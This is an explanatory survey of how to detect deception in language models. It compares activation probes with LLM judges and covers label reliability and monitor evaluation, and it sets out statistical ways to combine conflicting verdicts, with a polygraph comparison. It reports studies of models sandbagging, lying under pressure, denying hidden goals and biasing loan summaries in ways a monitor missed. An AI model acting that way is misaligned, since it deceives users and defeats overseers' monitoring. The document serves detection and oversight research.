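The second test was easier because it used only answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. This excluded 81–92% of each model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers by reading the text, so a judge that knows the facts can also detect these lies. The case for a probe is strongest when every available judge is censored in the same way as the suspect model.

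Output-based tools have also done better in some audits that look for an unknown hidden behaviour. According to *Telling FIBS*, tools that read a model's internals did not improve an AI auditor's performance in AuditBench. That task differs from scoring a response because the auditor has to work out what the model is hiding, which can't be learned from a deception score alone.

Some newer tools turn activations into words, but their descriptions can be wrong. Denamganaï tested one that writes an English explanation of a model's activations. A true explanation beat explanations of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a false version that differed in a single claim, the true explanation won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons on average, which could be chance. An auditor might therefore identify the topic correctly but accuse the model of the wrong thing.

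Output-based detectors can also fail in unfamiliar settings. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts as lies or truths. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Training on more datasets together didn't help. Sandbagging examples were especially hard for detectors trained on other lies, as they had been for simple probes.

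Larger models often did better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about the responses. Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 to clean up their labels, which changed about a quarter of them. Another language model may agree with GPT-5 about what counts as a lie, which could inflate its score. Their result still suggests that narrow training partly causes poor transfer, whether the detector reads activations or text.

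### Which kind has the better record?

The evidence doesn't favour one kind of detector everywhere, and probes now vary widely in quality. In the table below, a simple probe is a linear probe that reads one layer and was trained on narrow data. A broad probe was trained on varied data like FIBS.

| Situation | Better record | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about public facts | A judge that checks the facts | Fairly firm. It held across three model families, but the judge needed careful instructions on the harder dataset. |
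| The chain of thought is available and candid | A judge that reads it | Moderate. The judge won clearly, but on lies selected for being visible in the reasoning. |
| A simple probe in a new setting | A judge | Fairly firm. Several teams have found inversions. |
| Sabotage by an agent, with its reasoning hidden | A broad probe | Moderate. One team tested three large models in two environments, and the agents had instructions to sabotage. |
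| Denial of a hidden goal, with only a transcript | Neither | Firm. A probe can't run, and identical text can be true or false. |
| Denial of a hidden goal, with access to the model | A broad probe or the model's yes/no probabilities, about equally | Moderate for ranking and weak for verdicts. All eight organisms share one base model. |
| Censored subjects, with a judge that knows the facts | No clear winner | Weak. Simple probes failed, and broad probes had only clear-cut answers to sort. |
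| Discovering an unknown hidden behaviour | Output-based tools | Weak. The audits measured whether tools helped an investigator, not whether verdicts were correct. |
| A trained lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning | Unknown | Both main studies excluded such lies. |

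## Does agreement across runs show that a verdict is correct?

Agreement between runs is good evidence of correctness only if the detector is right more often than wrong and its mistakes on one run are independent of its mistakes on the next. If it gets each verdict right with probability $p$, and the two runs err independently, they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If two runs agree 90% of the time, the probability $p$ that a run's verdict is correct is either about 0.95 or about 0.05. Knowing that the detector beats chance rules out the lower value.

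A detector's mistakes are seldom independent across runs. A detector that mistakes sarcasm for lying will probably do so every time it reads the same sarcastic reply. One that flagged every response longer than 100 words would give the same verdicts on every run, whatever its accuracy.

In psychological testing, reliability is how consistent a test's results are, and validity is whether it measures what its users think it measures. Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test's scores and the truth can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a detector with a reliability of 0.5 can't reach a correlation above about 0.71. High reliability allows a higher correlation but doesn't guarantee one. Repeated runs can therefore show that a detector is too noisy to use, but not that it responds to deception.

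### Judges that are consistent and biased

Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested were highly repeatable but clearly favoured one answer position. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. Position bias is how far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer is from one half, so 0 means no preference and 0.5 means the judge always picks the same position.

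Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B's agreement with the answer key was only 0.289 (kappa), the third lowest of the 21 judges.

Norman and colleagues advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling a judge reliable when its measured reliability exceeds 0.95. Passing this check is also weak evidence of validity. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002), yet its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.603, only slightly better than the 0.578 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was position-biased.

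A deception judge that rates one transcript at a time can't favour an answer position, but it could have another consistent bias, such as flagging every refusal. An auditor can test for such biases by changing a feature of the transcript that has nothing to do with honesty and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

### A detector that recognised the model

A detector can also learn to recognize which model wrote a text rather than whether the text is deceptive. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested whether classifiers trained to separate deceptive text from honest text could detect sandbagging. The classifiers read embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a piece of text. They caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% interval 82–94%) in tests that mixed text from different models, but 2% (0–8%) when the honest and deceptive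 texts came from the same model.

The classifiers had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could even distinguish one model's honest answers from another's. Rerunning them would not have exposed this, even on new responses, as long as one model supplied the honest answers and another the deceptive ones, because a model tends to write in much the same way every time. Probes can have a similar flaw when their training labels fit two explanations equally well, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals.

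Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that the auditor trusts reads another model's work and rates how suspicious that work is. The suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so the monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. Wrong answers can come from a sandbagging model or from an honest model that lacks knowledge of the subject.

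Lin and colleagues recommend comparing honest and deceptive answers from the same model, and controlling for whether the answers are correct. They also recommend giving the detector two sets of honest answers, which it should fail to tell apart. They designed a method with these problems in mind, based on consistency across contexts, and it caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. In same-model comparisons, the prompts may still differ, because researchers often need an instruction or a threat to make a model sandbag. A classifier could then learn to recognise the effects of that prompt instead of the sandbagging.

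### The missing answer key

All of these checks assume that somebody knows which responses are deceptive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack good enough examples of strategic deception. To label a response as strategic deception, a researcher needs to know the right answer and also has to make a claim about what the model believed and was trying to achieve.

Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex than to an attempt to influence what someone believes. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, with no idea that its owner will think it needs the toilet. Smith and colleagues want to test detectors on deliberate attempts to mislead, but many models in existing tests may be more like the dog. For example, researchers trained one model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice.

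Another example is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It might have planned this or just acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

Researchers can try to separate plans from reflexes by changing what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it is probably acting from habit. For a language model, this test depends on the model believing the new scenario.

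Role-play makes it hard to judge whether a verdict is correct. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President's question about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that everything was secure. MASK's rules would label the reply dishonest, but the model also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story.

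Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Larger and newer models generally rated most of the prompts as unconvincing. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more likely to rate the prompts as implausible.

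A model may also say something false because it is following an awkward instruction. In one test, the user claims to be making a biological weapon, asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that meant to deceive the user would presumably not have revealed this.

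Prompts can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But when they had given Gemini a MASK persona, simply asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was honest.

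Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was merely obeying the prompt. They rejected this explanation because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. But an obedient model might also respond differently to the two prompts, since only the "pretend" prompt implies that Gemini isn't Qwen. The experiment leaves both explanations open, which is an example of the labelling problem they describe.

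Their working definition is that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict what the system does. This works fairly well for animals because observers already know roughly what an animal wants. If a hungry dog walks past an open cupboard full of food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A chatbot also does little except talk, so there are few actions to compare with its words.

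The argument applies mainly to strategic deception. An auditor who only needs to know whether a model misinforms customers may not care whether it does so by plan or by habit. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that today's detectors might work on strategic deception, but nobody can demonstrate this without trustworthy examples of it.

### How often do the labels change?

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, for example by threatening to delete a chess-playing model if it played too well. If the new answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, where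 a model favours a message because it appears to be its own.

Some of the responses originally labelled as lies were the result of ordinary randomness. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 80% of the time, whatever the user thinks. If the user favours no, the model will say yes to the neutral question and no to the user in 16% of trials ($0.8 \times 0.2$), and each of these trials will look like sycophancy.

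The new labels are uncertain too. Hopkins and colleagues compared five judge models with one human annotator on 65 examples, and GPT-5 agreed with the human on 53 of them, or 82%. This comparison left out self-sycophancy, the category whose labels had changed so often. The researchers also measured how often each judge agreed with the majority of the five:

| Category | Judges' average agreement with their majority | Majority's agreement with the human |
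|---|---|---|
| Games | 97% | 60% |
| Factual lies | 93% | 80% |
| Existing datasets | 88% | 80% |
| Unfaithful explanations | 86% | 70% |
| Sycophancy | 86% | 90% |
| Sandbagging | 85% | 90% |
| Tool use | 80% | 80% |

The judges agreed with one another most about games, where their majority verdict matched the human's least often. The human labelled only ten examples in each category, and five for tool use, so the 60% match rate for games could easily be bad luck. The human may also have made mistakes, and the table's two columns appear to come from different samples. Still, the table gives no evidence that judges are more likely to be right where they agree more.

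Random labelling errors can't easily explain why the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned on the reviewed labels reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong at random, a detector whose true AUROC is $A$ will appear to have an AUROC of

$$A(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon.$$

If 25% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. But the score on familiar lies was 0.95, which is possible only if no more than 5% of those labels are wrong at random. Random errors could therefore explain the low scores on new kinds of lies only if the labels for those lies were much less accurate.

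If labelling errors follow a pattern, a detector can learn the pattern. For example, if the labels count every agreement with a mistaken user as a lie, a detector can score well by recognising agreement. It will then fail on sandbagging, where that pattern is absent. A detector can therefore score well on familiar lies even when the labels are often wrong.

The way the detectors transferred between tasks fits this explanation. Training them on false claims of inability in one task helped them detect deliberate underperformance at chess, which looks similar, but training them on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

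Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may not have access to the cause of its own answer. In one of their settings, a few examples taught the model that a star marks the correct option, and the researchers then put the star next to a wrong one. Some models chose the starred option and justified it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. The dataset labels this a lie about the model's reasoning. But if the model had no access to the real cause of its choice when it wrote the explanation, it was making up a plausible reason and concealing nothing. Training a detector on such examples would not teach it to find hidden beliefs, because the examples would contain none.

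### Ways of checking what a model believes

The easiest way to check what a model believes is to ask it the question without any pressure, and taking several samples makes the check more dependable. A model that answers yes 80% of the time will answer yes five times in a row only 33% of the time, so requiring five matching answers removes many uncertain beliefs. The check fails if the pressure changes the belief itself, because the answer given without pressure then describes a belief the model no longer holds. It also fails if the model lies in ordinary conversation.

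A model's answers to questions about itself are especially unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B eleven questions about sandbagging, such as whether its training had taught it to underperform, it wrongly answered yes to six.

A task can sometimes reveal a belief without a direct question, as with the French translations that Cooney and colleagues used to check their model organisms. This is stronger evidence than a direct answer because the model has to use the information. But only some beliefs have consequences that are easy to test, and Smith and colleagues point out that a model could be playing a role throughout the task. In the star experiment, the star clearly influenced the model's choice, but the model may still have been unable to report it.

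Researchers can also try to implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that treat a fictional fact as true. They then know what they tried to teach, but still have to find out whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues describe earlier work in which this method worked inconsistently, failing more often when the fact was implausible. To check the result, researchers have to go back to questions and tasks, and the questions are much less useful if they have also trained the model to hide the belief.

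An auditor can avoid having to establish the model's motive by claiming only that the model said something it believes to be false. Examples of knowing falsehoods are much easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. The narrower claim could also help with misleading answers that contain no falsehood, because follow-up questions may force the model either to admit the truth or to state something false.

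The claim still depends on what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may believe that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Role-play also remains difficult because it's unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a false statement.

EleutherAI gives an example of open pretence that the Liars' Bench benchmark counts as deceptive. The response began with the correct answer, that Ankara is in Turkey. It then included a notice that a deceptive answer would follow for the exercise, and ended with the false answer that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

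All of these checks work best on simple facts, such as capital cities, because a model states them consistently and a prompt is unlikely to change its answer. They are much weaker on hidden goals, where an auditor may have no neutral answer to compare with and no task that clearly requires the goal.

### What happened with the polygraph?

The polygraph records signs of bodily arousal, such as heart rate, breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) focused on validity because a consistent test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

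The report found little research on whether the most common type of polygraph test gives the same result twice. Examiners often choose some of the questions themselves, so two examiners could plausibly reach different verdicts on the same person.

The report had more evidence on accuracy. Its accuracy index, which is equivalent to AUROC, had a median of 0.86 over 52 laboratory datasets and 0.89 over seven datasets from real investigations. The National Research Council thought that these figures probably overstated accuracy in practice. Across studies, the share of liars that the test caught at a false positive rate of about 10% ranged from 43% to 100%.

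Even where the polygraph beat chance, the theory behind it was weak. The National Research Council found no serious effort to show that the test works for the reasons its users give. Fear and anxiety can produce the same bodily responses as lying, so a truthful person who is nervous at every test could fail them all.

Polygraph researchers also lacked a clear way to tell which verdicts were correct. In a US Department of Energy programme to screen employees for spying and sabotage, 85 of the first 2,000 people showed suspicious responses, and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor security lapses. If the programme aimed to find serious breaches, and none of the 85 was hiding one, then all 85 were false alarms. But examiners seemed to count such admissions as successes. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could assess the programme's accuracy without first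 agreeing on what it was meant to detect.

Later reviewers have mostly reached similar conclusions. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) found that the quality of later research had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. Some proponents claim an accuracy of 90% or more. According to Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?*, the psychologist William Iacono's evidence suggests that polygraphs correctly identify 75% of guilty people and about 57% of truthful ones, a balanced accuracy of 66%. US agencies still use the test in security clearances.

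Polygraph studies of real investigations often treat a confession as proof of guilt. The National Research Council warned that this probably makes the polygraph look more accurate than it is, partly because the test result can affect whether someone confesses. Undark describes 56 exonerated people who had taken a polygraph during interrogation and then falsely confessed. Examiners reached a definite verdict in 36 of these cases and cleared the person in only eight. Because every case involved a false confession, these numbers can't show how accurate polygraphs are in general. But a study that treated the confessions as proof of guilt would have counted the other 28 verdicts as correct.

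## How can conflicting runs be combined into one verdict?

How to combine runs depends on whether they scored the same response. If two runs score one saved response and disagree, one of them is wrong, and the auditor can treat the verdicts as votes on a single fact. If the model wrote a new response for each run, both verdicts may be right. A vote could then let an honest answer cancel out a lie, so the auditor should instead report the share of responses that are lies.

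That rate usually differs from the share of responses that the detector flags. If the detector flags a share $q$ of all responses, catches a share $s$ of lies and has a false positive rate of $f$, the estimated lie rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies, wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, and flags 80 responses out of 1,000. The estimated lie rate is $(0.08-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)$, or 4%. But if the false positive rate is actually 8%, the estimate falls to zero. When lies are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can produce a positive estimate when there are no lies, or an estimate of zero when there are some.

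An auditor who has several scores for each response should combine them into one verdict per response before calculating a rate across responses.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) point out in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that a simple count of flags is enough when one model answers equivalent versions of the same question. With several different models, a count loses information, because two flags from accurate detectors are stronger evidence than two flags from weak ones.

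### Counting votes

The simplest rules set how many runs must flag a response. This table assumes three independent runs, each of which catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest responses:

| Flag the response if | Lies caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any run flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two runs flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three runs flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

If a response is flagged whenever any single run flags it, false alarms increase with the number of runs. Ten independent runs, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag 9.6% of honest responses. To keep the total at 1%, each run would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and a threshold that strict can miss most lies.

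A stricter threshold can sharply reduce the share of cases a detector catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. If an auditor ran two such detectors with independent errors at the 1% setting and flagged a response when either did, the combined false positive rate would be about 2%. The pair would catch 34% of cases, compared with 56.8% for a single detector at the 2% setting.

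Majority voting works well if each run is usually right and the runs make different mistakes. Five independent runs that are each 80% accurate produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

More votes can also make a verdict worse. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, note that taking the majority of independent calls moves a judge's accuracy on each item further from 50%, up if it was above and down if it was below. If a judge correctly classifies a sarcastic reply on 40% of runs, a majority of five will be right only 32% of the time. The same problem affects lies in general when a strict threshold keeps the detection rate below 50%. At the 18.9% rate above, a majority of three independent detectors would catch only 9% of lies.

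### Averaging scores and stopping early

Averaging the scores before applying the threshold keeps information that a vote discards. If a judge rates one transcript 10, 7 and 7, and the cut-off flags scores of 8 or more, the transcript passes on a majority vote but is flagged on its average of 8. Scores from different kinds of detector need a common scale before averaging, such as each score's percentile among that detector's scores for known honest responses.

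The threshold also needs resetting, because averages vary less than single scores. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve, half of their variance comes from random noise between runs, and the threshold flags 1% of single honest scores. An auditor who averages four runs but keeps that threshold will flag only about 0.16% of honest responses and will probably miss more lies.

An auditor can save runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. In the sequential probability ratio test, the auditor multiplies a running total by each verdict's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that verdict is for a lie than for an honest response. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio is $0.80/0.05=16$ for a flag and $0.20/0.95\approx0.21$ for a clear verdict. Stopping when the total rises above 99 or falls below $1/99$ keeps both kinds of error to about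 1%. Two flags in a row are enough to stop, and so are three clear verdicts. A flag followed by a clear verdict gives a total of 3.4, so the test continues.

These error limits apply when the runs are independent. A detector that makes the same mistake on every run would flag an honest response twice, and the test would end with a high-confidence false alarm.

An auditor who is estimating a rate over new responses and may stop early needs a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checks. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one check, and checking after every response gives the auditor many chances to stop on a misleading result. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary intervals recalculated after each of 3,000 episodes contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of 200 trials, while confidence sequences did so in 99.5%. A confidence sequence's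 guarantee holds only if the model stays the same throughout and the tasks are drawn independently.

### From verdicts to a probability

Bayes' rule turns conflicting verdicts into a probability that the response is a lie. Suppose that 10% of responses of this kind are lies, and that the detector again catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest responses. After one flag, the probability of a lie is

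$$\frac{0.10\times0.80}{0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.05}=0.64.$$

If an independent second run clears the response, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.10\times0.80\times0.20}{0.10\times0.80\times0.20+0.90\times0.05\times0.95}=0.27.$$

Together, the two conflicting verdicts raise the probability of a lie from 10% to 27%, because a flag from this detector is stronger evidence of lying than a clear verdict is of honesty. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only 1% of responses were lies, a single flag would give a probability of 14%.

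Real runs are seldom independent. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the second run copies the first verdict with some probability and otherwise gives an independent one:

| Chance that the second run copies the first | Probability of a lie after two flags | Probability after a flag, then a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 27% |
| 80% | 68% | 27% |
| 100% | 64% | Cannot occur |

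Agreement is much less informative when the second run copies the first. Rescoring saved activations with a frozen probe belongs in the bottom row, where the second flag adds no information. The last column stays at 27% because the runs can disagree only when the second did not copy the first.

That changes if false alarms and correct flags repeat at different rates. Suppose the second run copies the first 80% of the time for honest responses and 50% of the time for lies. A flag that disappears is then weaker evidence of a false alarm, and the probability of a lie after a flag and a clear verdict rises to 48%. If the rates are swapped, it falls to 13%. An auditor therefore needs to measure repeatability separately on known lies and known honest responses before interpreting a vanished flag.

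### When the error rates come from a different test

The 80% and 5% in these calculations would normally come from a test set, and they may be wrong for the responses under audit. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models, pooled over two kinds of deceptive response. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for responses that the models wrote under an instruction to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for those they wrote without one.

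A judge's detection rate can also vary between transcripts. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but 18–48% in the longest third. Longer transcripts could differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause, but a single detection rate would clearly be wrong for many transcripts.

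In the Bayesian example, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 30% reduces the probability after one flag from 64% to 40%. If a second run then returns a verdict of "clear", the probability falls only to 33%, because the detector misses most lies. An auditor who kept using the 80% figure would put too much trust in both verdicts.

### How much does another vote add?

Statisticians often summarise dependence by asking how many independent votes would carry the same information. If the errors of $n$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

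$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of votes is worth only two.

For repeated runs of a single judge, the correlation can be even higher. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models check ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On a balanced set of answers, correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The researchers also simulated a judge with a false acceptance rate of 15% and a false rejection rate of 10%:

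| Correlation between ratings | Accuracy of one rating | Accuracy of a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

At the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured, nine extra runs would improve accuracy by about two points at best.

Using different judges helps more, but a panel of them is worth fewer independent judges than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 94% predicted for independent judges and 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key and chose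 many sentences that divided them, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the panel was also worth only two independent judges on a different task with a fixed answer key.

Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on pairs of responses with known preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The errors of these and other leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models.

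Mixing strong and weak judges gave a panel more independent information, but not always better verdicts. The effective number, which describes how much the judges' errors overlap, was 3.83 for eleven mixed judges and 1.41 for the three strong judges. But the majority verdict of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. An auditor therefore also needs to know how many errors the judges make.

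All three studies tested judgments other than deception, so their correlations are only a rough guide to deception judges. An auditor can calculate $\rho$ directly from labelled responses by recording which ones each detector gets wrong.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Labelled lies are scarce, so it would be useful to estimate detectors' error rates from their verdicts alone. Latent-class models are designed to do this by treating the truth about each response as an unobserved category and estimating the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

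The best-known version comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. Let $\theta$ be the share of lies, and let detector $j$ have a detection rate of $s_j$ and a false positive rate of $f_j$. If a verdict $v_j$ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the probability of any pattern of verdicts is

$$P(v)=\theta\prod_j s_j^{v_j}(1-s_j)^{1-v_j}+(1-\theta)\prod_j f_j^{v_j}(1-f_j)^{1-v_j}.$$

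The software typically starts with majority votes as provisional labels. It uses them to estimate each detector's error rates, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is a lie, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Estimating detectors' error rates and the share of lies from yes/no verdicts alone normally requires at least three detectors. Three detectors have six unknown error rates, two per detector, and the share of lies is a seventh unknown. Their verdicts have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies provide exactly seven independent numbers. With two detectors, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

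Hui and Walter's 1980 method works with only two detectors if they are run on two groups of responses with different shares of lies. The groups together give six numbers, as many as the unknowns, which are each detector's two error rates and each group's share of lies. An auditor might use responses written with and without an incentive to lie as the two groups. But the method requires each detector to have the same error rates in both groups, and a prompt that changes how often a model lies could easily change a probe's false positive rate as well.

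Both methods also assume that, once the truth about a response is fixed, the detectors' errors are independent. The covariance between two detectors' verdicts shows why this matters. Under independence, it is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_j,v_k)=\theta(1-\theta)(s_j-f_j)(s_k-f_k),$$

so detectors agree more when they are more accurate. If two judges both mistake sarcasm for lying, that shared mistake also makes them agree more, and the model misreads the extra agreement as accuracy.

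Zhang and Martinez tested the standard model on repeated ratings from a single judge. It underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value. Adding a correlation parameter helped considerably, and on the balanced set those intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But that version generally needs at least five ratings per item, and it separated right from wrong answers poorly when the judge was weak.

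A better formula for combining verdicts can't recover information that the verdicts don't contain. In Kohli's test with nine different judges, the Dawid–Skene method was slightly less accurate than a plain majority vote, at 70.7% compared with 72.0%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, without independence or some outside information about accuracy, the votes are compatible with any share of lies from 0% to 100%. Minimum accuracy figures from a labelled sample narrow this range. Suppose a detector flags 12% of responses, and the auditor knows that it catches at least 70% of lies and passes at least 95% of honest responses. Ignoring sampling error, the share of lies must be between 7% and 17%.

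Labelling a random sample of the responses under audit is more dependable than modelling the votes. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-judge model rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. An estimate that also used human labels for a random 10% of cases stayed within one point on average. But for deception, the accuracy of those labels is limited by the evidence about what the audited model believed. A latent-class model has the same limitation, less visibly, because its hidden category is whatever the detectors tend to agree on, which might be role-play instead of lying.

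### Merging probes with judges

Probes and judges use different evidence, so their errors may overlap less than those of two judges. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of factual errors in financial question answering, gives some support for this. When a model gave the same answer on all eight resamples, a probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single signal from the output reached only 0.55 to 0.63. However, the probe lost much of its accuracy on a different set of questions, and the study examined honest errors rather than lies.

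One way to combine the judge and the probe is to show the judge the probe's scores along with the transcript. The benefit is how much the judge improves on its unaided verdicts. Natarajan and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Parrack and colleagues that compared judges with and without the standard deception probe and tried several ways of combining the probe's scores. Unlike a fixed average, a judge could in principle disregard the probe's flag on obvious fiction, but a judge that relies too heavily on the probe would repeat its false alarms.

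Cascades combine a probe with a language model mainly to reduce computing costs. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe for harmful requests, a cheap probe scores every request. The probe decides the cases that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and the language model decides the rest. The drawback for detecting deception is that the language model never checks a lie that the probe confidently clears.

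*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several cascades for spotting conversations with serious consequences. Sending cases near the middle of the probe's range to a language model and averaging the two scores consistently beat the alternatives, such as taking the higher score or replacing the probe's score with the language model's. Taking the higher score is much like flagging a case whenever either detector does, so it would let through both detectors' false alarms. The gain from averaging still depends on the detectors' errors being sufficiently uncorrelated.

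In the Aletheia's Quest deception detection contest, EleutherAI combined its judge's score with the suspect model's own yes/no assessment of the conversation, weighting the two equally. This raised average balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890, but AUROC by only 0.019. For Nemotron on the harder dataset, AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.905.

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of adding a probe, because EleutherAI used one only for a narrow set of transcripts. That probe compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction to lie with cases where it disobeyed the same instruction, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising the instruction.

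SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, with AUROCs of about 0.97 with internal access and 0.95 without it. Both teams gained only about 0.02 from internal access. According to EleutherAI, SAIN used a fine-tuned model, a single pass over each transcript and extensive prompting. The teams' scores come from validation sets on which they could submit repeatedly, whereas Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) bases the final ranking on average AUROC on held-out datasets, which doesn't test thresholds.

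Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several probes that each specialise in one type of deception. This could catch more kinds of lie, but the false positive rate would depend on how the probes' verdicts were combined. If 16 such probes each had a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, flagging a response whenever any probe did would wrongly flag 15% of honest responses.

### Letting a detector abstain

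The simplest way to let a detector abstain is to leave a gap between the thresholds for "honest" and "deceptive" and give no verdict when a score falls inside it. A panel can abstain when its members disagree. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a measure of this disagreement called vote entropy, which is zero for a unanimous panel and highest for an even split. Vote entropy can't identify errors that every judge shares, such as the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong in Kohli's study.

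*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) presents a probe that can abstain. It classifies whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. "Neither" covers statements the model has no basis for judging, such as a claim about the location of an invented city. A probe with only two labels has to classify such a statement as true or false, sometimes with high confidence.

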